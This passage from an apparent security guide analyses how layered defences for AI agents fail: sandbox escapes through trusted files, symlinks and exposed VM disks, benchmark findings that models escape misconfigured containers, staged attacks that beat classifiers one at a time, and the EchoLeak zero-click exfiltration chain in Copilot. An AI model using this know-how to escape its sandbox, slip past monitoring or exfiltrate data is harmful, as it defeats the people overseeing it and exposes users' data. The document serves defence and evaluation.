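Claude Code's defaults broadly match the mandatory controls and leave most of the recommended ones to the developer. However, NVIDIA's rule about configuration covers more than settings files. It also covers the instruction files, extensions and tool definitions that agents load, because an attacker who changes one of them can influence every later session. NVIDIA wants users to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve changes to them in the tool.

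Anthropic and NVIDIA differ most on exceptions. NVIDIA considers it inadequate to ask the user once and allow the same action from then on, since a later request to an approved site may carry something different. But asking every time brings back the stream of prompts that the sandbox was meant to reduce. NVIDIA therefore proposes a policy with four tiers. First, the company using the agent blocks access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override this. Second, the agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files. Third, a short list permits specific operations outside the workspace that the work requires. Fourth, the sandbox blocks everything else unless the user approves that single case.

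For the finance team, the first tier would cover the clerk's saved keys and the credential for releasing payments. The second would cover September's folder, and the third would include the request for exchange rates. If the team has written the third tier well, the clerk should almost never encounter the fourth.

A company also has to prevent its staff from loosening the policy. Claude Code combines the company's lists with each developer's own, so a developer can add entries. Administrators can lock the lists of readable folders and permitted domains, but not the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

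### When something outside trusts the wrong file

Several known failures left the sandbox intact. Anthropic received reports of three such flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. At start-up, the program read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Those settings can include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's command before deciding whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now reads and runs nothing from a project's settings until the user has accepted the folder, and Anthropic advises other developers to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet.

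The fix relies more on the user's answer to the trust question. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that everyone agrees to trust a project because the agent is unusable otherwise. His company had found that local files opened in the built-in browsers of several coding tools could read the rest of the disk. Microsoft and Anthropic cited the trust question when they declined his reports, although Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later.

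Pillar's findings, published in July 2026, show a more general form of the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues write that, in almost every case, the agent didn't need to break its sandbox, because a program outside the sandbox later ran or trusted a file the agent had written in its permitted folder. A developer's project folder contains settings for other programs, including code editors and Git, and some of those settings specify commands to run. The designers had wrongly assumed that an agent limited to this folder couldn't affect the rest of the computer.

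In one case, an agent in Cursor could alter the project's copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. A Cursor extension outside the sandbox then ran that copy to check its version. In another, agents in three products could reach Docker's background service, which had far more control over the computer than they did. The sandbox in Google's Antigravity blocked only a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete.

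Cursor fixed the flaws Pillar reported in its product. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their priority because it considered the attacks hard to carry out. Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handover, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the vendors' fixes confirm that many of the flaws were real.

Cohen and colleagues recommend sandboxes that block everything not explicitly permitted, and limits on which background services an agent can reach. They also recommend running outside helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible, and requiring approval whenever the agent changes a file that can start a program. NVIDIA's third mandatory control addresses much of the same risk.

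A hijacked script in the finance team's sandbox could also save a spreadsheet containing a macro, a small program inside the file. The sandbox would allow this, and if the clerk opened the file and enabled the macro, it could run with the clerk's permissions. Software outside the sandbox could prevent this by accepting only a format that can't contain macros.

### Links that lead outside the folder

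A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, and a program that opens the link usually gets the file at that location. If software checks only whether the link's own name is inside the permitted folder, an agent can write through the link to a file outside that folder. The software has to follow the link first and then check the destination. Anthropic mentions this as a trap in Cowork's file controls.

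ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that the security company Wiz found this mistake in six coding assistants. In some, the approval prompt showed the link's harmless name instead of its real destination, so even a careful user would have approved the wrong destination. Another, Windsurf, changed the file before the "accept" and "reject" buttons appeared, so the buttons could only undo the change.

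Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Anthropic rejected the report about Claude Code, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, but current versions do follow links to their destination. Anthropic's argument is hard to accept where the prompt named the wrong file, because the user never approved a change to the real one. Claude Code's built-in file tools rely on its permission system instead of the sandbox, so the operating system's rules for shell commands would not catch a mistake here.

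### Containers and virtual machines with openings

The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes*, which describes a joint benchmark with the University of Oxford, reports that leading models can reliably escape containers with common misconfigurations, such as excessive privileges. The updated paper, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), adds that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, saturates the public version of the benchmark. A developer therefore can't assume that a hijacked agent will miss a configuration mistake. The container should have only the privileges the task requires, an up-to-date kernel, and no access to the service that controls other containers.

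A virtual machine can have the same kind of opening. Anthropic had said that Cowork's virtual machine could access only the folder the user shared and Claude's own settings folder. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI found in July 2026 that the Mac's whole disk was also attached to the virtual machine, accessible only to its administrator account. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel let ordinary code gain that account's powers and access the user's files. The separate kernel did not protect those files because the disk was already attached to the virtual machine.

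Anthropic closed the report as informative and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem, but The Next Web reports that people who still run it locally remain exposed unless they tighten the configuration themselves. It is safer not to attach a disk that the task doesn't need, since a rule about who may use it can fail.

### Damage inside the permitted folder

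Even a sandbox that works perfectly lets the finance team's script change the files it is supposed to work on, so hostile text could make the script delete September's payments or alter a few amounts. NVIDIA excludes inaccurate or manipulated output from its guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility.

Developers can limit this damage by restricting what the script may do with each file. Cowork can attach a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. An overlay file system stores the script's changes in a separate layer and leaves the originals untouched, so the user can inspect the changes before applying or discarding them. Sandlock aims to build the same preview into its sandbox. The finance team could attach the payment records as read-only and have the script write its matches to a new file, which ordinary code could compare with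 the records before anyone uses it.

The permitted folder may also contain secrets. Apache Magpie warns that its layers don't protect a password saved in the project, because the agent's file-reading tool can load it into the model's context. Read-only access doesn't prevent this, so Anthropic suggests copying only the necessary files into the sandbox.

The sandbox also does not prevent the change to Northgate's bank details, because the assistant makes that change through a permitted tool that runs outside the sandbox.

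### Monitoring that can't see inside

Companies often install endpoint detection and response software on staff computers to watch for suspicious programs and file changes. When large customers evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The isolation that confined the agent also blocked the monitoring, so the whole virtual machine appeared as a single process. Moving to the cloud didn't solve this, because the agent now works on computers where the customer has no monitoring software.

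Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of Cowork's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A proxy outside the sandbox can also log every outgoing request. For the local programs that act on an agent's files, Cohen and colleagues recommend recording which files the agent wrote and which outside programs later opened them.

Logs are also less useful when an attacker steers an agent through its permitted tools. Anthropic points out that after a successful theft, the log contains only an authorised request that worked. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect the results of tool calls before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

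## How much protection the layers give together

Every layer in the finance team's system misses some attacks. The number that get past all of them depends on how often each layer fails and whether the layers fail on the same messages.

Suppose, using invented rates, that the screen on incoming text misses 5% of attacks, the check on the agent's web requests misses 10%, and the sandbox's network proxy misses 2%. An attacker who wants the supplier list has to get past all three. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack succeeds is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, every attack that gets past the proxy also gets past the other two layers, so 2% of attacks succeed, which is 200 times as many.

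| How the layers fail | Attacks that get through | Out of 10,000 hostile messages |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.01% | 1 |
| All together on 1% of messages, independently on the rest | About 1% | About 100 |
| Together as far as possible | 2% | 200 |

Each layer has the same miss rate in all three rows. In the middle row, the messages that get past every layer account for 100 successful attacks, and the other 9,900 messages add less than one. A developer would gain much more by finding out what those 100 messages have in common than by tuning the layers one at a time.

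### Why layers fail on the same message

Layers often run on similar models. A company may use one vendor's models both to choose actions and to review them, and a message that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Using different vendors helps only partly, since forged approvals written for Claude also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases.

Changing the model doesn't help when the fault lies in the software around it. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the agent program OpenClaw with five leading models. OpenClaw passed group chat messages to the model under the same role as messages from the agent's owner. All five models obeyed hostile group messages in all 15 cases.

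A single false claim can also get past several layers. "Northgate has been bought and now uses its parent company's bank" may mislead the model that reads the invoice, the model that reviews the tool call and the clerk who clicks "allow". For this reason, Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from its reviewer.

Network layers often share an allowlist. If the web tool and the sandbox's proxy load the same list, one bad entry opens both. Against an attacker who knows about the entry, the two layers' miss rates rise from 10% and 2% to 100%. Only the text screen is left, and it would let through 500 of 10,000 messages from that attacker. That exceeds the supposed worst case of 200 because the 2% miss rate was an average over attackers who didn't know about the entry.

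Several protections can also depend on one proxy, which may block unlisted sites, keep API keys out of the sandbox and record outgoing requests. A bug in the proxy could disable all three, leaving no record of any theft.

### Two stacks against fixed attacks

Few researchers have measured layers both separately and together. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, using a customer-support chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. Their first layer screens the user's message with a list of known attack phrases and a small classifier. The second labels each piece of text by origin, tells the model which origins to obey, and scans retrieved documents for commands. The third checks the answer for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's usual manner.

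The paper reports tests of every combination on GPT-4o and two small open models. The last column below, which isn't from the paper, shows what each combination would let through if the layers failed independently. The screen, for example, lets through 44.2/71.4, or 62%, of the attacks that work without any defence.

| Layers switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
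| None | 71.4% | |
| Screen | 44.2% | |
| Labels and scan | 51.8% | |
| Audit | 38.6% | |
| Screen, labels and scan | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Screen and audit | 26.7% | 23.9% |
| Labels, scan and audit | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% |

The full stack did better than it would have if its layers failed independently, probably because they cover different attacks. The second layer scans the documents, which the screen doesn't check. When one layer checks what another can't, they miss the same attack less often than independent layers would.

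Together, the screen and the audit did slightly worse than they would have if their misses were independent. Both use the same small model to turn text into numbers, so they may miss some of the same attacks. But the gap is only about eight of the 284 test attacks and could be due to chance.

In Ahmed and colleagues' results, the three layers cut the success rate by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points when used separately, a total of 79.6, and by 60.1 points when used together. This contradicts their claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual ones.

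Each attack was a single message that nobody revised to beat the defence. The paper's headline figure of 5,080 samples includes training data and harmless questions. Many attacks were paraphrases of one another, and the paper describes no step to keep paraphrases of the same attack out of both the training and test sets, so the classifier may have trained on near-copies of the test attacks. Even so, 32 attacks succeeded. Twelve used wording the screen didn't recognise, and eight were mild suggestions in documents rather than commands.

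*LivePI* used a more realistic setting. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Their 169 fixed attacks included attempts to forward private email, turn off the firewall and transfer money. Without an added defence, 10.7% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least resistant.

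The attack success rate fell from 27.2% to zero when two layers were added to the agent running GPT-5.3-Codex. One layer searches incoming text for known injection patterns. The other applies fixed rules to each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person.

That zero counts every call sent to a person for approval as a stopped attack, although people approve many bad requests. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules for this test environment and say the result is not evidence of general protection. The 169 cases came from only 12 kinds of attack, and none adapted to the rules. Since the published rate is for both layers together, it doesn't show whether their failures overlap.

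### What repeated attempts do to a stack

An attacker can also keep trying. If attempts are independent and each has probability p of getting past the whole stack, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an even chance of success, an attacker needs about 6,900 attempts if p is 0.01%, but only 35 if p is 2%.

Measured success rates are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the formula predicts. They are lower when targets differ in difficulty, as they probably did in the tests of Claude Opus 4.7. Suppose an attacker has ten goals, of which nine are impossible and the tenth succeeds on 20% of attempts. The average success rate is 2%, so the formula predicts 64% after 50 attempts, but the attacker achieves only one goal in ten. If that goal is a company's bank records, though, the attacker will almost certainly reach them within 50 attempts.

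Measured rates are higher than the formula predicts when attackers learn from failure. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a second model tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's instructions. The second model sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds and revised them based on the replies. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with built-in safety filters off.

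The nine configurations were no defence, each of six defences alone, all six together, and all except the output filter. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Each reply's score rose by 0.3 for every secret it revealed, and by smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions. A score of 0.9, equivalent to revealing all three secrets, counted as a critical leak.

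| Defence | Critical leak |
|---|---|
| Pattern filter and classifier on the input | Round 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | Round 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Stated priority for the developer's instructions | Round 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end | Round 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | None in 500 rounds, but 23 small leaks |

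The five defences that broke resisted for many rounds and then failed suddenly. With security rules at both ends, 0.4% of attacks leaked something in the first 25 rounds, compared with 3.8% over the whole run, so a short test would have made the defence look much safer than it was. The chance of success rose as the attacker learned, which the formula does not account for.

The last row is the study's best evidence for layering. It leaves out the filter, and each of the remaining defences had failed on its own. Together they let fragments of a secret through in 23 of 5,000 attacks. No reply scored above 0.1, so none contained a complete secret in plain form.

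The output filter's perfect record calls for more caution. The filter's rule and the test's scoring both looked for exact text, so both could have missed a secret that the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells this kind of testing, acknowledge this limitation. Their count of 15,000 attacks is also unclear, since the six runs they describe would make 30,000. The filter works for a few known strings, but it can't recognise a false account number that it has never seen.

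### Beating the layers one at a time

The adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used to break 12 published defences mostly targeted one defence at a time. In *STACK* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the AI safety group FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford attacked a whole stack of defences. The stack protects against users who ask for dangerous information, so the attack's success rates can't be applied to prompt injection. But it has the common structure of an input classifier, a model and an output classifier.

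The strongest version used Google's Gemma 2 for both classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues set all their classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which they consider too strict for most products. An attack that rephrased each request up to 40 times never succeeded on their most dangerous set of requests. Their staged attack, which finds a way past each component and then combines those methods, succeeded on 71% of the same set.

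With the invented miss rates, an attacker who has to beat three independent layers at once, without knowing which one refused, needs 1/0.0001 = 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can work on each layer separately and reuse what worked needs 20 + 10 + 50 = 80. Each layer's miss rate is the same in both cases, but the second attacker doesn't have to get past all three in the same attempt.

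The attacker therefore benefits from knowing which layer refused. At the time, an attacker could see this in Anthropic's programming interface for Claude Opus 4 and could infer it for GPT-5. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike and running every layer even after one has refused, so that attackers can't tell from the response time which layer it was. The finance team should likewise avoid automatic replies that tell a supplier which check rejected an invoice.

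Hiding this information doesn't stop the attack completely. In a second test, McKenzie and colleagues developed their attack on a stand-in stack with different classifiers, then used it on the real one. It succeeded on 33% of the requests and needed only 40 rephrasings of each request on the real stack. To counter this, they recommend using classifiers that differ from any public model, for example by training them on private data, and tightly controlling access to those classifiers. They also say this version of the attack would have failed against a classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it.

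The stack still helped, because the staged attack succeeded less often against it than the ordinary attack did against the same model without classifiers. Of the four studies of stacked defences, only *STACK* and the comparison of nine configurations used adaptive attacks.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attack get past several layers of defence. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit the flaw by emailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private documents, and its answer would send data from those documents to the outsider. The employee didn't have to click anything, and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that this was the first known "zero-click" attack on an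 AI agent.

Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the protections the researchers bypassed. The account of the repairs below comes from Reddy and Gujral (2025), *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information.

| Protection | Assumption that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for injections in incoming text | An injection would read like an instruction to an AI. This email addressed its human reader | Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some settings |
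| Removal of outside links from answers | The filter recognised every way of writing a link. It missed a valid alternative notation | Copilot now removes that notation from incoming outside text |
| Removal of outside images from answers | The same assumption, but the browser loads images without a click | Copilot now removes embedded images from incoming outside text |
| Content Security Policy | Servers on permitted Microsoft domains would not fetch from elsewhere. A Teams service did | Not described. The service could refuse outside addresses, or the list could exclude it |
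| Source references in answers | Copilot would name the email it had used. The email asked it not to | Not described. Software could add references from its own record of what it retrieved |

The five protections failed for about three reasons. The link and image filters missed the same notation, so they acted as one layer. An email posing as ordinary business correspondence got past the classifier and stayed out of the references by citing compliance. Only the Content Security Policy failed for an unrelated reason, because a permitted server forwarded requests, a problem that has weakened other allowlists too.

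Each protection added work for the researchers, but they also used each failure to decide what to try next. Their first working version needed the employee to click a link. They switched to images, which the browser blocked, and then looked for a permitted service that would forward the request. One route through SharePoint required the employee to accept an invitation, so they kept looking until they found the one through Teams.

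Removing links and images from incoming mail doesn't fully make up for flaws in the output filter, because a model can write a link that wasn't in the email. The output filter should parse the answer the same way as the software that displays it, or allow only plain text and links the application has built itself.

Commenting on the disclosure, Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the attack. Reddy and Gujral suggest that assistants answer questions about internal projects only from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. This would have stopped EchoLeak however the email was worded. But the finance team's assistant has to read outside invoices, so the team would need to limit its access to private data or its ways of sending data out instead.

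Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing its servers in May, before the disclosure on June 11. Microsoft said no customers were affected. Ravia writes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page says organisations can set Copilot to ignore outside email. The page may be describing the options that reportedly came with the fixes.

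Attacks with several steps are now common. Brodt and colleagues divide them into seven stages, from entering the model's context to causing harm. They report in their abstract that 21 of 36 studies and incidents involved at least four stages, but give the number as fifteen in their introduction. Defenders can try to intervene at each stage, but attackers can skip stages. A defence against persistence, for example, doesn't protect against a theft that needs only one session.

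### What the extra layers cost

False alarms accumulate because a harmless message has to pass every layer. If the three layers in the chatbot study raised false alarms independently, at their separate rates of 5.1%, 1.3% and 6.7%, they would stop 12.6% of harmless questions.

Ahmed and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of only 4.8% for the full stack, less than the 7.4% for the second and third layers alone. They say this is because the earlier layers leave fewer attacks for the audit to deal with. But false alarms are harmless questions that get blocked, and adding a screen in front shouldn't make later layers block fewer of those. The test had only 224 harmless questions, so the true rate may well be higher.

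Even a 4.8% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 invoices are hostile and the stack catches 89% of them, staff will see about 9 real alarms and 480 false ones. If they have to check 55 alarms to find one attack, they will start to skim. The defence in *LivePI* interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls on ordinary tasks. Zhao and colleagues caution that their rules didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks and that a stricter policy would interrupt more often.

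The delay depends on the kind of layer. The chatbot's three layers added a median of 61 milliseconds, which users would hardly notice beside the model's response time. Separation by design adds more delay, because systems such as CaMeL and Progent make the models do extra work.

The biggest drawback of these defences is often that they stop the agent from doing some of its work, as the tests of FIDES showed. Neither *LivePI* nor the comparison of nine configurations reports how many legitimate tasks the defended system completed, so their zeros don't show how much work the defences prevented.

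Every layer also needs upkeep. Ahmed and colleagues plan to retrain their classifier monthly on human-reviewed cases. Policies and allowlists need regular attention too. A neglected layer can be worse than none if the team relaxes another check because it believes the neglected one still works.

### What each layer covers

| Layer | What it stops | What it can't stop | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
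| Input marking and screening | Crude and familiar injections | Plausible lies and attacks revised to beat it | Separation by design, and holds on risky changes |
| Separation by design | Hostile text that tries to add or change steps | False values in fields without a policy, and tasks where the agent must follow a document | Output checks |
| Output checks | Malformed, unauthorised and oversized requests | A valid request based on a false claim | A hold until someone confirms the claim with an independent source |
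| Domain checks | Connections to unlisted sites | Leaks through a permitted service | Rules for particular accounts and paths |
| Exact-address checks | Fetches of addresses that contain private data | Signals sent by choosing among public addresses, and requests from scripts | A limit on fetches, and the sandbox's proxy |
| Sandbox | Scripts that read other files or connect directly | Harm through permitted tools, and files that outside programs trust | Output checks, and limits on what outside programs open |

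Closing the gap in each row requires a layer that relies on different information. A second classifier adds little to the first when neither can determine whether Northgate has changed banks, but a phone call to Northgate can settle it.

### The hostile invoice, twice

Suppose the hostile invoice comes with a spreadsheet of line items, and both contain the hidden text. The model that plans the assistant's actions reads neither file. A second model reads the spreadsheet so that it can write a script to match the items to the company's records. The script can read the supplier list because it needs the supplier numbers.

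In the first run, every layer works as designed. In the second, the team has put a whole cloud storage service on its allowlist because some suppliers deliver invoices there. Anyone, including the attacker, can rent space on that service.

| Step | All layers sound | Bad allowlist entry |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reads the invoice and spreadsheet | Misses the text, which looks like a supplier's note | Same |
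| Plan tries to save the new bank details | The account number has an untrusted label, so the update stops | Same |
| Clerk phones Northgate on the number on file | Northgate has not changed banks, and the clerk rejects the update | Same |
| Second model writes the script | The script includes lines that send out the supplier list | Same, but the destination is the attacker's storage space |
| Check on the script's command | Passes, because the command looks ordinary | Same |
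| Exact-address check | Does not apply, because the script doesn't use the browsing tool | Same |
| Sandbox's proxy checks the destination | The attacker's site is not on the list, so the proxy refuses | The storage service is on the list, so the proxy allows the upload |
| Result | No loss, and a refused connection in the log | The supplier list is gone, and the log shows an upload to an approved service |

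The bank details were safe in both runs because the label and the phone call don't depend on the allowlist. Once the script existed, only one layer still protected the supplier list, because the screen had missed the text, the separation didn't extend to the model that wrote the script, and the exact-address check didn't apply. Anthropic's desktop agent lost files in the same way when its proxy allowed an upload to another customer's account.

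A narrower allowlist entry would have blocked the upload. The team could also run the matching script without a network connection, since it needs only local files, or give it a table of supplier numbers instead of the full list. Using the table would limit the loss even if somebody later added another bad allowlist entry.
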